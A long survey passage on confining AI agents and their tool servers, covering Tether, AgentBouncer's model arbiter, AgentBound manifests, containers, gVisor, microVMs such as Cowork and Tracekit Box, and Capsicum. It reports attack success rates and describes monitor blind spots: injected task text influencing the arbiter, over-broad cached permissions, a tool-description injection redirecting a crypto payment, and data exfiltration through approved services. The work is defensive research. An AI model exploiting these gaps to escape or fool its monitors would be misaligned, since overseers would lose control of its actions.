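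Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy, including that data marked secret never reaches the agent. The proof covers runs of any length but applies only to the translated actions. If the translation overlooks a way of copying data, the proof no longer applies to what happened on the machine. Early versions of Tether did overlook some, including hard links, which give one file several names. When a model tried to defeat Tether on ten tasks, its attack success rate fell from 40% to zero after two rounds of repairs.

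### Tether's results

In their main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from the benchmarks MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs wrongly stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
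| Auto mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

Tether's perfect score applies only to attacks it can model. The test left out runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that can be detected only by examining content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it will probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

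Some false alarms are hard to avoid. When an agent searches the whole disk, it opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether has to treat the agent as having read them, even if it never uses their contents.

Tether is awkward to use with a tool server because it stages one shell command at a time and stops tracing when the command exits. A server that keeps running between calls counts as a background process, which a strict policy would block. To stage the patch checker, a user would have to start it again for each call.

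### Effects that cannot be staged

A command usually needs a reply to its network request before it can continue, so Tether can't hold the request until the command ends. Instead, Tether checks what the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it. Suppose the patch checker sends an approved request to the package host and then tries to delete a system file. Tether can discard the deletion but can't take back the request, so any unlabelled private data in the request has already been sent to the package host.

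A temporary copy works well for files on the user's machine. For a payment, a message or a change to somebody else's database, the monitor has to allow or block the action before it happens, using the information available at that point. Ligatti and colleagues described this problem for email.

### AgentBouncer: asking a model about the task

Labels are useful only if someone knows in advance which files are secret and which actions to restrict. Joos and Pradel built AgentBouncer for software tasks whose needs nobody can fully list in advance. When no standing rule covers a system call, a language model called the arbiter decides whether the call suits the user's task.

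AgentBouncer intercepts the call before the kernel carries it out and turns it into an access request. The request consists of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the tool wants to read or write. AgentBouncer then goes through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. **Exact cache.** It checks whether the arbiter has already decided the same request during this run.
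2. **Preset profile.** It looks for a standing rule. The default profile has 60 permissions for things that almost every task needs, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. A user can add prohibitions, but the default has none.
3. **Promotion cache.** It checks whether the arbiter has already approved a whole directory that contains the resource.
4. **Arbiter.** It gives the model the user's task, the tool call and its description, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request itself.

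The arbiter refuses any unsafe action, however necessary, and allows any safe action that the task clearly needs. For other actions, the less obvious the need, the more certain their safety must be. The arbiter can therefore allow a change to the startup file for one task and refuse the same change for another.

When the arbiter allows an action, it can extend the permission to a directory. For instance, if a test writes one file to its own temporary directory, the arbiter may approve the whole directory.

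All outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the arbiter can check the full address and the content. A refused call fails with a permission error, and the tool can often continue without it. AgentBouncer then tells the agent what the arbiter refused.

A typical task produced 28,167 access requests. Even in this system, a fixed preset profile decided almost 97% of them, and the arbiter decided about eight requests.

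### A test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals, such as sending out a configuration file or adding an attacker's login key. They combined each with a real programming task from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and tried it in four ways:

- The task description contains an added instruction to run the attack.
- A malicious tool does its advertised job but also runs the attack.
- A harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description presents it as a required check.
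- The project contains harmful code that runs along with its tests or when a program imports it.

The malicious tools fill a gap in AgentDojo and the other benchmarks discussed earlier, whose tools had no hidden side effects. One, almost identical to the hostile version of the patch checker, confirms that a patch applies cleanly and then deletes a system file that holds group passwords.

The agent and the arbiter both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the attack success rate for all 340 attacks and for the 85 with malicious tools, then the share of programming tasks solved when there was no attack.

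| Defence | What it checks | All attacks | Malicious tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 100% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Each tool call, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 89.41% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | The first prompt, with a model | 84.12% | 100% | 75.29% |
| Llama Guard on tools | Each tool call, with a model | 11.47% | 12.94% | 1.18% |
| Drift | Each tool call, against a plan | 83.53% | 100% | 67.06% |
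| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 50.59% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 7.06% | 72.94% |

Six of the 85 malicious tools succeeded against AgentBouncer. Drift and the prompt check stopped none, because neither the prompt nor the call contained any sign of the attack. Some attacks failed against AgentSpec, but only because it refused so many harmless calls that the agent sometimes never reached the malicious tool. Llama Guard on tools allowed almost as few attacks as AgentBouncer, but it blocked most of the agent's work.

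AgentSentinel shows why a monitor should act before the event. It observes system events while a tool runs, has a model judge them, and kills the process if the model finds them unsafe. It correctly flagged the deletion of the group password file, but only after the file was gone. In 24 of the 340 cases, the attack took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in another 37 it took partial effect. Unlike AgentBouncer, it also had no access to web addresses or the content of requests. It judged the attacker's connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with two for AgentBouncer.

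Joos and Pradel ran the competing systems themselves and had to adapt some of them, for instance by translating AgentSpec's rules from Python to shell commands. Those systems might have scored better if their own developers had set them up, but tuning wouldn't remove the blind spot of checks on tool calls.

AgentBouncer also rarely disrupted normal work. It wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Commands that list files, for example, often try to look up user names but show numeric IDs if they can't.

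### The same system without the arbiter

In another run, Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything that the preset profile didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. Even 8.24% overstates how well the agent worked. The agent never managed to write its changes to the source code, but it could sometimes still produce a patch, and the benchmark scores the patch that the agent submits.

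The result is clear for that particular profile, which allows only what all tasks have in common. It therefore doesn't allow writing to the project, which a programming agent usually needs to do, and that omission caused most of the failures.

The run is much weaker evidence about a profile fitted to a known tool. The developer knows that the patch checker needs to write to one project folder and a temporary folder and to download from one package host. Adding those permissions would remove the main cause of failure, but the test didn't include such a profile. The agent in the test could also run any shell command, so its needs were much harder to predict than those of a tool with a single job. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough when the task follows a known pattern.

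Like the Landlock and seccomp policy for the patch checker, a fitted profile should still stop attacks on keys, system files and unknown hosts, but not damage to the project. For a familiar tool, it therefore makes sense to start with a fitted profile and use an arbiter, if at all, for the remaining requests.

### When the arbiter is wrong or out of date

Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer were ambiguous steps, such as reading a file that might be sensitive and doing nothing else with it. In other cases the arbiter had too little information. When a tool tries to write to the shell's startup file, the arbiter does not receive the content to be written, and five of the 20 attacks of this type succeeded. Similarly, code that does damage only when an automated build runs it the next day may look harmless when the tool writes it.

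An attacker can also try to influence the arbiter. AgentBouncer therefore withholds tool results from the arbiter, but the arbiter still reads the user's task and the agent's explanation, both of which may contain text from a stranger. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the attacker could add to the task description and 7.06% of the time otherwise. The result doesn't depend on one model, since 7.65% of attacks succeeded with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter. But a model's judgement isn't guaranteed to be correct, and Joos and Pradel recommend combining AgentBouncer with restrictions on what the agent can reach.

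The caches also introduce errors, because they reuse a decision for the rest of the run even if it is no longer correct. If the arbiter allows a script to run and someone then changes the script, the cache will allow the new version too. AgentBouncer still checks what the changed script does, which limits the damage.

Extending a permission to a whole directory is riskier. In one run, a harmless command read the list of active processors, and the arbiter extended the permission to all of `/sys`, the directory where Linux exposes system information. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without another check. The caches caused two of the 36 successful attacks.

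The two-state rule shows another problem with this assumption. A download that was harmless before the patch checker read the passwords may be harmful afterwards, and AgentBouncer has no labels to record the change. A user who knows which file is secret would do better to protect it with a label than to rely on the arbiter to detect the change.

AgentBouncer may also still have the gap between check and use described in the previous section. Joos and Pradel write that allowed system calls "proceed as usual", which may mean the supervisor answers them with "continue". The 340 attacks can't settle this question, because they come from a general collection of risky code, not from an attacker who knew how AgentBouncer works.

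## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

AgentBouncer's arbiter has to evaluate requests for the developer's private key only because the key is on the machine where the tool runs. The alternative is to run the tool in an environment that doesn't contain the key. A container gives the tool its own view of the machine, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. A user-space kernel runs as an ordinary process and handles those calls itself. A virtual machine gives the tool a complete kernel of its own. None of these requires changing the tool's code, but someone still has to decide what to put in the environment.

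### How Linux builds a container

Linux has no single container feature. Docker and similar programs combine several kernel features, mainly namespaces, mounts and control groups. A namespace gives the processes inside it what looks like their own copy of something the whole machine shares. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types:

| Namespace | What it separates | Effect on the patch checker |
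|---|---|---|
| Mount | The directory tree | It can have a tree without the developer's home directory |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | It has no route out unless somebody adds one |
| PID | Process numbers | It can't see or stop the developer's other programs |
| User | User and group numbers | It can be administrator inside and an ordinary user outside |
| IPC | Message queues | It can't read messages between other programs |
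| UTS | The machine's name | It can have its own machine name |
| Cgroup | The top of the control-group tree | It sees its own group as the top |
| Time | Some system clocks | It can have a different time since startup |

The container program fills the new directory tree by mounting directories, or attaching them at chosen places in the tree. It usually starts with an image (a prepared set of system files and libraries) and adds any host directories the user names.

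Control groups can cap the memory and processor time that a group of processes uses, and the number of processes it may create. According to the Linux man page *cgroups(7)*, a group further down the hierarchy can't exceed the limits set above it, so the patch checker can't escape them by starting more processes. Namespaces protect one container's data from another, which control groups, as Docker points out, don't do.

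A developer might start the patch checker's server like this:

```
docker run --rm -i --network none \
  --memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 200 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/webshop,dst=/home/dev/webshop \
  patch-tools
```

The option `-i` keeps the standard input open, so MCP messages reach the server as before. The private key isn't in the container, so it needs no rule. If the checker deletes a system file, it deletes the container's copy, which Docker discards afterwards. A runaway test suite can't use more than two gigabytes. The checker can still weaken a test in the project, because the developer mounted that directory for writing. It can't reach the package host until the developer replaces `none` with a network that connects to it.

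### What a container has to trust

The trusted computing base of a container includes the whole host kernel, the program that sets up the container and the container's settings. Docker's background service normally runs as root and will share any host directory with a container on request, even the top-level directory of the file system, so a tool that can send commands to this service is not contained. Docker also leaves user namespaces off by default, so root inside a container has the same user ID as root on the host, although with far fewer privileges. Docker's documentation warns that the default privileges and mounts may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or in combination with a kernel flaw.

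Because containers share the host's kernel, flaws in that kernel have repeatedly let programs escape their isolation. A seccomp filter can reduce the kernel code a program can reach by blocking system calls, but blocking more calls breaks more programs, so a filter for arbitrary programs has to allow many calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes Amazon's software for small virtual machines, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224.

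### A kernel that runs as a program

gVisor, an open-source project, avoids this choice by writing the kernel's side of the conversation again. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process on the host that behaves like a Linux kernel towards the tool. It has its own process table, memory management, file systems and network stack. If the patch checker asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and answers without asking the host anything. Even the kernel log is the Sentry's invention. A program that reads it receives startup messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

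Some requests need the host. In the standard design, when the tool opens a project file, the Sentry sends a request to a companion process called the Gofer because it can't open the file directly. The Gofer manages the container's files and returns an open file. The Sentry runs in an almost empty environment, under a strict seccomp filter that allows only a limited set of host calls.

By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept the tool's system calls, not to decide which to allow. It can also use the processor's virtualization features through KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. Either way, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, the tool's call never continues into the host kernel. The host therefore doesn't read the tool's arguments a second time, which was the weakness of a monitor that returns "continue". Ostia's broker used the same idea for opening files, and gVisor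 extends it to the whole system-call interface.

A tool can use only the kernel features that gVisor's developers have rewritten, so an unusual program may fail. The trusted computing base is also harder to describe than a container's. To take over the host through a system call, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry, then the host kernel through the few calls the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, so one flaw is unlikely to exist in both. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many memory errors. But the Gofer, the program that starts the sandbox, the host's control groups and the network rules must all work correctly too.

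gVisor protects against flaws in the kernel, not against a careless mount, such as one of the whole home directory. gVisor also doesn't claim to stop side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from the processor's behaviour.

Anthropic uses gVisor containers when Claude runs code for users of claude.ai, its chat service. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, not the user's machine, and its files last only for the session. The containers therefore need to keep customers apart from one another and from Anthropic's systems. Isolation is easier here because the code doesn't need access to a user's home directory or local database.

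*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An internal audit found 12 service keys in one agent's shell startup file, where any process could read them. The new design puts each agent in a gVisor container and keeps its keys in a neighbouring container, which adds them to approved requests. Network rules restrict each type of agent to a short list of destinations. Maiti reports four serious findings over 90 days, all about exposed credentials. These findings are a good reason to move the keys, but they aren't evidence that the gVisor boundary would hold.

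### A separate kernel under a hypervisor

In a virtual machine, the tool makes its system calls to a guest kernel, usually a standard Linux kernel. The processor separates the guest's memory from the host's. When the guest attempts an operation that the hardware can't complete inside the virtual machine, control passes to the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. A program called the virtual machine monitor imitates devices such as a disk and a network card.

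Agache and colleagues assume that the guest kernel may be hostile. The tool can therefore use all of the guest kernel's features without weakening the host's protection, and nobody has to decide which of the 224 system calls are safe. The design also suits unmodified tools, because Firecracker had to run the existing Linux programs of Amazon Lambda customers without changes or recompilation.

The trusted computing base no longer includes the guest kernel, but it now includes the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020. Firecracker, written in Rust, had about 50,000 because its developers left out everything that short cloud jobs didn't need, including the ability to boot Windows. Such a stripped-down virtual machine is called a microVM. KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, added another 120,000 lines.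 Firecracker also relies on the host for scheduling, memory management and storage, so the host kernel still has to work correctly even though the tool can't call it directly.

| Boundary | What answers the tool's system calls | Main parts that must work |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel | The host kernel, the container program and its settings |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, the Gofer, the host kernel and the sandbox settings |
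| Virtual machine | The guest kernel | The processor, the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor, the host kernel beneath them and the sharing settings |

Designers of agent sandboxes often treat a virtual machine as the strongest choice, and with good reason, since a tool has to get through an extra kernel and a narrow set of devices to escape. gVisor's developers object that hardware virtualization alone does little to determine how secure a sandbox is. They argue that emulating a device can take more complicated code than handling a simple system call, and that a flaw in that code is just as dangerous. They have an interest in defending their own product, but their point about devices is sound, and it is why Firecracker emulates so few.

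For most ways the patch checker could misbehave, which of the three boundaries the user chooses matters less than what they let through it. In all three, the tool can't reach a key outside the mounts unless it breaks the boundary. A stronger boundary is useful when the tool is hostile enough to attack the kernel.

### AgentBound: a manifest and a container

Somebody still has to choose the mounts and network routes for every tool. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, starts from a manifest, a short file like the one in an Android app, in which a server's developer lists the permissions the server needs. To decide which permissions a manifest can list, they collected 16 uses of agents from the literature, matched each to Android's permissions, and compared the result with macOS's permission system. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone and added some that desktop programs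 need, such as access to environment variables, which often hold service keys.

A manifest for the patch checker would contain roughly this:

```
description: Applies a patch to a project and runs its tests
permissions:
  mcp.ac.filesystem.read
  mcp.ac.filesystem.write
  mcp.ac.system.exec
  mcp.ac.network.client
```

These permissions are general. The manifest declares that the checker needs to write files, but not which ones. When the agent starts the server, AgentBound prompts the user to approve specific permissions, here read and write access to `/home/dev/webshop` and connections to the package host. If the agent requests access to something the manifest doesn't cover, such as an environment variable, AgentBound aborts the start. The manifest can name a service that the server always contacts, but if directories change from run to run, the user must approve them each time.

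AgentBound then starts the unmodified server in a Docker container and translates the approved permissions into settings:

1. It mounts the approved directories, either read-only or for reading and writing.
2. It sets only the approved environment variables.
3. It downloads and installs the server's package inside the container.
4. It looks up the addresses of the approved hosts and adds them to the container's firewall with `iptables`, a Linux tool for network rules.
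5. It blocks all other traffic and lets the server run.

The order of steps three and four matters because the network is still open during installation, when scripts in the package can run. A malicious package could therefore act before its network limits exist, exposing any directory already mounted. Installing the package in a separate container without the user's files would prevent that exposure.

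Firewall rules based on addresses have the weakness already seen in Systrace, since several websites can share an address. Large services also change their addresses. Maiti reports having to update such rules regularly. AgentBound looks up each name only at startup, so a long-running server may lose access to a service it is allowed to reach.

### Manifests for 296 servers

Few servers come with a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests from source code and documentation. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and could download 296. One model drafted five manifests for each server, and a second merged them after checking the code.

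Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them. The general manifest alone therefore distinguishes poorly between servers. An ordinary server can read files, read keys and use the network, which is all it needs to leak data. Most of the protection has to come from the specific directories and hosts that the user approves.

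The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9%, but this number rests on few replies:

| Outcome | Share of the 96 requests |
|---|---|
| No response | 74% |
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17.7% |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4.2% |
| Still under discussion | 4.2% |

The 80.9% acceptance rate comes from 21 developers, of whom 17 accepted their manifest and four rejected it. Developers who answered the request may also differ from those who ignored it. One developer objected that the server only called web services and did not need to read files. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to the exact ones the server uses, which AgentBound does when it asks the user.

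A manual check gives firmer evidence. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. Each manifest involved 17 decisions, and the two versions agreed on 787 of the 816 (96.5%) and were identical for 28 servers. But most decisions are easy (hardly any server needs a microphone, for example), and nobody checked whether the two researchers would have agreed with each other. Where the versions differed, the model had usually left out a permission. This is safer than granting an unneeded one, because the server fails visibly and somebody adds the permission.

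Neither check protects against a dishonest developer. A manifest written from malicious code may accurately list the access that the malicious part needs, and a developer who wants the user's keys can declare a need for them. The user's consent is then the only protection. Bühler and colleagues tested the Google Maps server and the three other altered servers with manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. A user who has only the malicious version can't generate such a manifest.

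### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

The first test used a server that the researchers wrote to steal an SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access also restricted, it couldn't read the key.

They then tried 14 servers from two public collections. These fall into four groups:

| Result | Servers | What they tried to do |
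|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | Contact a substituted address, read confidential files, or misuse file or shell access |
| Depends on the attack used | 1 | Combine several of the other attacks |
| Not blocked, within granted permissions | 2 | Redirect a payment made through another server, or inject commands into a permitted database |
| Not blocked, outside AgentBound's aim | 3 | Manipulate the model, or exploit a flaw that touches no system resource |

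In the redirected payment attack, the tool description of a server that reports the time includes an instruction to send any cryptocurrency transfer to a different address. The misled model then calls a legitimate payment server, which contacts its usual service with the wrong recipient. Each container works as intended but does not stop the attack, because each server uses only what the user granted it. A check on the payment call could have compared the recipient with the user's request.

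The database attack stays within the server's permissions because the harmful command travels over the database connection, which the server needs and AgentBound therefore has to allow.

These tests confirm that the container enforces a suitable policy on servers that were not written to support it. They provide less evidence about whether users would choose such a policy, because one of the testers gave consent and the researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing. A hurried user might approve access to the whole home directory. Bühler and colleagues also include Docker, the Linux features it uses and the servers' language runtimes in the trusted computing base, and suggest additional kernel restrictions in case Docker has a flaw.

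### Cowork and its virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, because it wanted a boundary that is always on. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can judge a shell command, but Cowork's users often can't, so asking them to approve an exception is little help.

The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and process table. It receives only two folders from the host: the workspace folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited session token that Anthropic can cancel separately. The user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option suits an agent that should edit documents but not delete them, though the agent can presumably still overwrite their contents.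 Like Systrace, Cowork has to follow links before it checks a path.

Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the guest kernel, so they would remain in force even if Claude gained complete control of the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest. Even the two outside it can't protect the workspace from Claude or stop data from leaving through an approved service, as happened when Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

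The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. No process outside it had the authority to run a command unconfined, whereas Claude Code's launcher can. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop, which talks to the model and chooses tools, to the host, while the code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, which is reasonable for that code because the same file and network limits apply to it.

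Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. They were harder to audit inside it, their dependencies broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some couldn't work with the host programs they needed, such as a local database. Cowork now treats these servers like any other software that a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

For an untrusted tool, this second move matters much more than the first. If the patch checker is a local MCP server, Cowork's virtual machine no longer contains it, and it runs with the user's rights unless somebody confines it separately. Docker's agent sandboxes also leave local servers on the host. A buyer told that an agent "runs in a virtual machine" should therefore ask where its tool servers run.

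Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the companies that used it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software could detect the virtual machine as one process on the host, but not the programs and files inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not live monitoring. A container is easier to observe because its processes run on the host's kernel.

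### One boundary or several

AgentBound puts a boundary around each tool server, while Cowork's first version put a single boundary around the agent and everything it ran. The difference matters when tools need different access. In Bühler and colleagues' example, an agent writes documentation using one server that reads the source code and another that fetches web pages. If each server has its own container, the first can read the files but has no network access, and the second can contact the documentation website but has no access to the files. If both run inside one boundary, it has to allow both file and network access, and either server could then read the source code and send it out.

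Separate boundaries don't stop a misled agent from passing text from the first server to the second. In the example, the fetch server's list of permitted websites still keeps the source code from reaching an attacker's site. The containers also don't cover tools built into the agent program, such as its shell. And every tool needs its own policy, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) instead runs the entire coding agent in a microVM on a Mac and assumes that the agent itself has turned hostile, for whatever reason. Anything the agent starts inside the microVM, including its built-in shell and any local tool servers, is subject to the same limits. One command mounts the current directory and starts Claude Code. A small server on the host adds credentials to the agent's requests, so the credentials aren't kept inside the microVM.

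Prasakis distinguishes between protecting the host from the agent and preventing data inside the microVM from being sent out. SideKernel does the first better than the second. Its network is either open or closed to everything except Anthropic's model service. To let the patch checker reach its package host, the developer would have to give every program in the microVM access to the internet. SideKernel also forwards every port that a program opens in the microVM to the same port on the Mac, so a hostile program could offer a service on the Mac without approval. The agent can change or destroy anything in the mounted directory.

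Prasakis accepted these risks deliberately, for convenience. In an informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, only 26 currently used a sandbox, even though a third of the group worked in security. Current and former sandbox users most often complained about setting everything up again, network problems and sharing files. The sample is too small and too technical to represent developers in general, but convenience still matters because a sandbox gives no protection when people switch it off. SideKernel's own security has had no formal review, so the argument that it is secure relies on its design.

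*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each job in a new Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM's only connection to the outside is vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. Over vsock, the host offers three services, which handle running commands, outgoing connections and startup settings. The program inside can't look up domain names by itself, so it can't hide data in those lookups.

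Box sends each command or connection for approval to the signer, a separate program on the host that keeps a signed record and that the agent can't reach. Box treats everything inside the microVM as hostile, including the small program it puts there to carry out its requests, so the host limits and checks each message from the microVM. If a connection leads to a server that isn't on the allowlist, a person has up to two minutes to approve it. As in Kodathala's gateway, the agent never holds the service keys. It has a placeholder for each, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real key on requests to that service.

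Box also handles project files differently from the other designs. It gives the job a copy of the project without the version history or files that usually hold credentials, such as those ending in `.key`. When the job ends, Box returns the changes as a patch. Nothing reaches the real project until somebody applies the patch and the signer allows every file in it. Changes to files that control automated builds need extra consent. If the patch checker weakens one of the tests, the developer's own copy stays intact until the patch is applied, and the developer can read the change first. The signer relies on details such as the file's name and a digest of its content, which don't show that the new test is worse, so a person has to notice the problem.

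All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on real hardware. They confirmed, for instance, that the microVM had no outside network interface and that Box blocked a key's placeholder in the wrong part of a request. The checks were scripted, and nobody has yet tested Box against a capable agent told to escape. Box doesn't use Firecracker's jailer, which would confine the Firecracker process. A program that broke through Firecracker would therefore have the rights of the account running Box, limited mainly by a seccomp filter. As with Cowork, activity inside the microVM is hard to observe. If the agent runs a script with a hundred commands, Box records only the command that started it and whatever crossed the boundary.

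Box can surround the whole agent, or an agent on the host can use it as a tool, creating a microVM for a risky command and reading the result. The agent can narrow the operator's limits but can't widen them. The operator should run the agent under a different account from Box, because an agent with a shell under the same account could approve its own connections. Shuru, another microVM program in Prasakis's comparison, also lets an agent on the host isolate individual tool runs. In this arrangement, the agent keeps the user's rights, and a command is isolated only if the agent sends it to the sandbox. That is adequate for a cooperative agent running an untrusted tool, but not for an agent that may itself be misled.

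A user who trusts neither the agent nor its tool servers can nest the boundaries, for example by running the agent in a virtual machine and each tool server in its own gVisor container inside that machine. gVisor's default mode suits this because it doesn't need virtualization hardware. The virtual machine contains the agent's built-in tools, and the containers stop the patch checker from using another tool's network route. A server that depends on a program on the host still has to run outside the virtual machine, where a Landlock policy or a Seatbelt profile may be the only boundary available.

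## Capability systems and programs not written for them

Inside a container or a virtual machine, a tool still opens files by name, and a kernel still grants or denies access based on the account the tool runs under. In a capability system, a process instead needs a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. A process without a capability for the developer's private key can't even request the file. But most existing programs expect to open resources by name, so someone has to change, recompile or wrap them.

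### The compiler that overwrote the bills

An operating system can record access rights in two main ways. It can keep an access list with each file, showing which users may do what. When a program names a file, the system looks up the rights of the program's user, which is how ambient authority arises. Alternatively, the system can give each process references to the things it may use.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in a formal model of programs that the two methods are fundamentally different, although they look equivalent because both record the same permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

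The compiler added usage statistics to a file in a system directory, SYSX, and wrote debugging information to any file the user named. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write in SYSX so that it could record the statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

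The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to state which one it was using for each file. Hardy therefore calls it a confused deputy. Checking the output file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX contained other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

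In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't pass a capability for it. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output to the statistics file by using the wrong capability, but a user couldn't cause that mistake by typing a file name.

A local tool server is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's rights, and it receives paths as text from an agent that a web page may have misled. If the patch checker receives `/home/dev/.ssh` as its project, the kernel checks the developer's rights, not those of the web page's author. An MCP argument can contain a name but not a capability, so whoever starts the server has to supply the capabilities.

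Linux uses the word "capability" differently. Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson explain in *Leash* (2025) that Linux capabilities are portions of the administrator's power. `CAP_KILL` lets a process end other processes, and `CAP_CHOWN` lets it change the owners of files, but neither refers to a particular process or file. A talk at BSDCan, a conference on BSD systems, compares such groups of privileges to silos, because a program that needs one privilege in a group gets all the others too. The permissions in a manifest such as AgentBound's also name kinds of access, not particular resources.

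### Capsicum: open first, then give up names

A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. A process can't use a descriptor by guessing its number. It has to open the file itself, inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. In the UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher solves Hardy's problem by opening the debugging file and passing its descriptor to the compiler, which has to be written to expect it.

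Ordinary file descriptors grant more access than they appear to. On most Unix systems, a process that opens a file its user owns only for reading can still change the file's permission bits through the descriptor. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, adds a list of rights to each descriptor. *Capsicum* (2010), by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, defined about 60 such rights, including rights to read a file or move to another position in it. A process can remove rights from a descriptor but can never add any.

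They demonstrated the system on tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic and has often had security flaws. The adapted program works like this:

1. It opens the network capture device with the user's ordinary rights.
2. It reduces the rights on the descriptors it holds. It can still write to the terminal, for example, but no longer read what the user types.
3. It calls `cap_enter`, which switches the process to capability mode.
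4. It reads and displays the traffic, using only the descriptors it holds.

In capability mode, the kernel refuses any request to look something up in a namespace shared between processes, such as file paths, process numbers or network addresses. A process cannot leave the mode, and its child processes inherit it. It can open more files only if they are beneath a directory whose descriptor it holds. With a descriptor for `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` there but not `../etc/passwd`.

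The kernel applies these limits when it resolves the path or descriptor. Anderson, Godfrey and Watson (2017), in *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum*, contrast this with Systrace, whose separate check allowed a race. Someone writing a seccomp filter may forbid one system call but forget another that has the same effect. Capability mode, by contrast, has the same fixed rules for every program.

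Tcpdump needed about ten lines of changes, but the first version could no longer look up host names. The standard C library reads its name-lookup settings only when a program first needs them, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending lookups to a local service. The compression program gzip needed 409 new lines, about 16% of its source. It seemed to run faster afterwards, until the researchers noticed that the chosen compression level wasn't reaching the sandboxed part. Google's Chromium browser, with 4.3 million lines of code, needed only about 100 lines of changes because its developers had already moved the risky work of displaying pages into separate processes.

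A program in capability mode often depends on helper services for tasks such as name lookup. In *Enhancing the Casper Library Security with Mandatory Access Control*, Wang and Hsu (2026) point out that FreeBSD's helpers run with standard privileges, and propose confining them too. Until the helpers are confined, they are part of the trusted computing base.

### Running an unmodified program in capability mode

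An unmodified program fails in capability mode before its own code starts. The system call that starts a program normally takes a path. The program file contains another path, to the linker that loads shared libraries, and the linker then looks for each library by name. Anderson and colleagues changed FreeBSD's linker to accept descriptors instead, and wrote a launcher called capsh:

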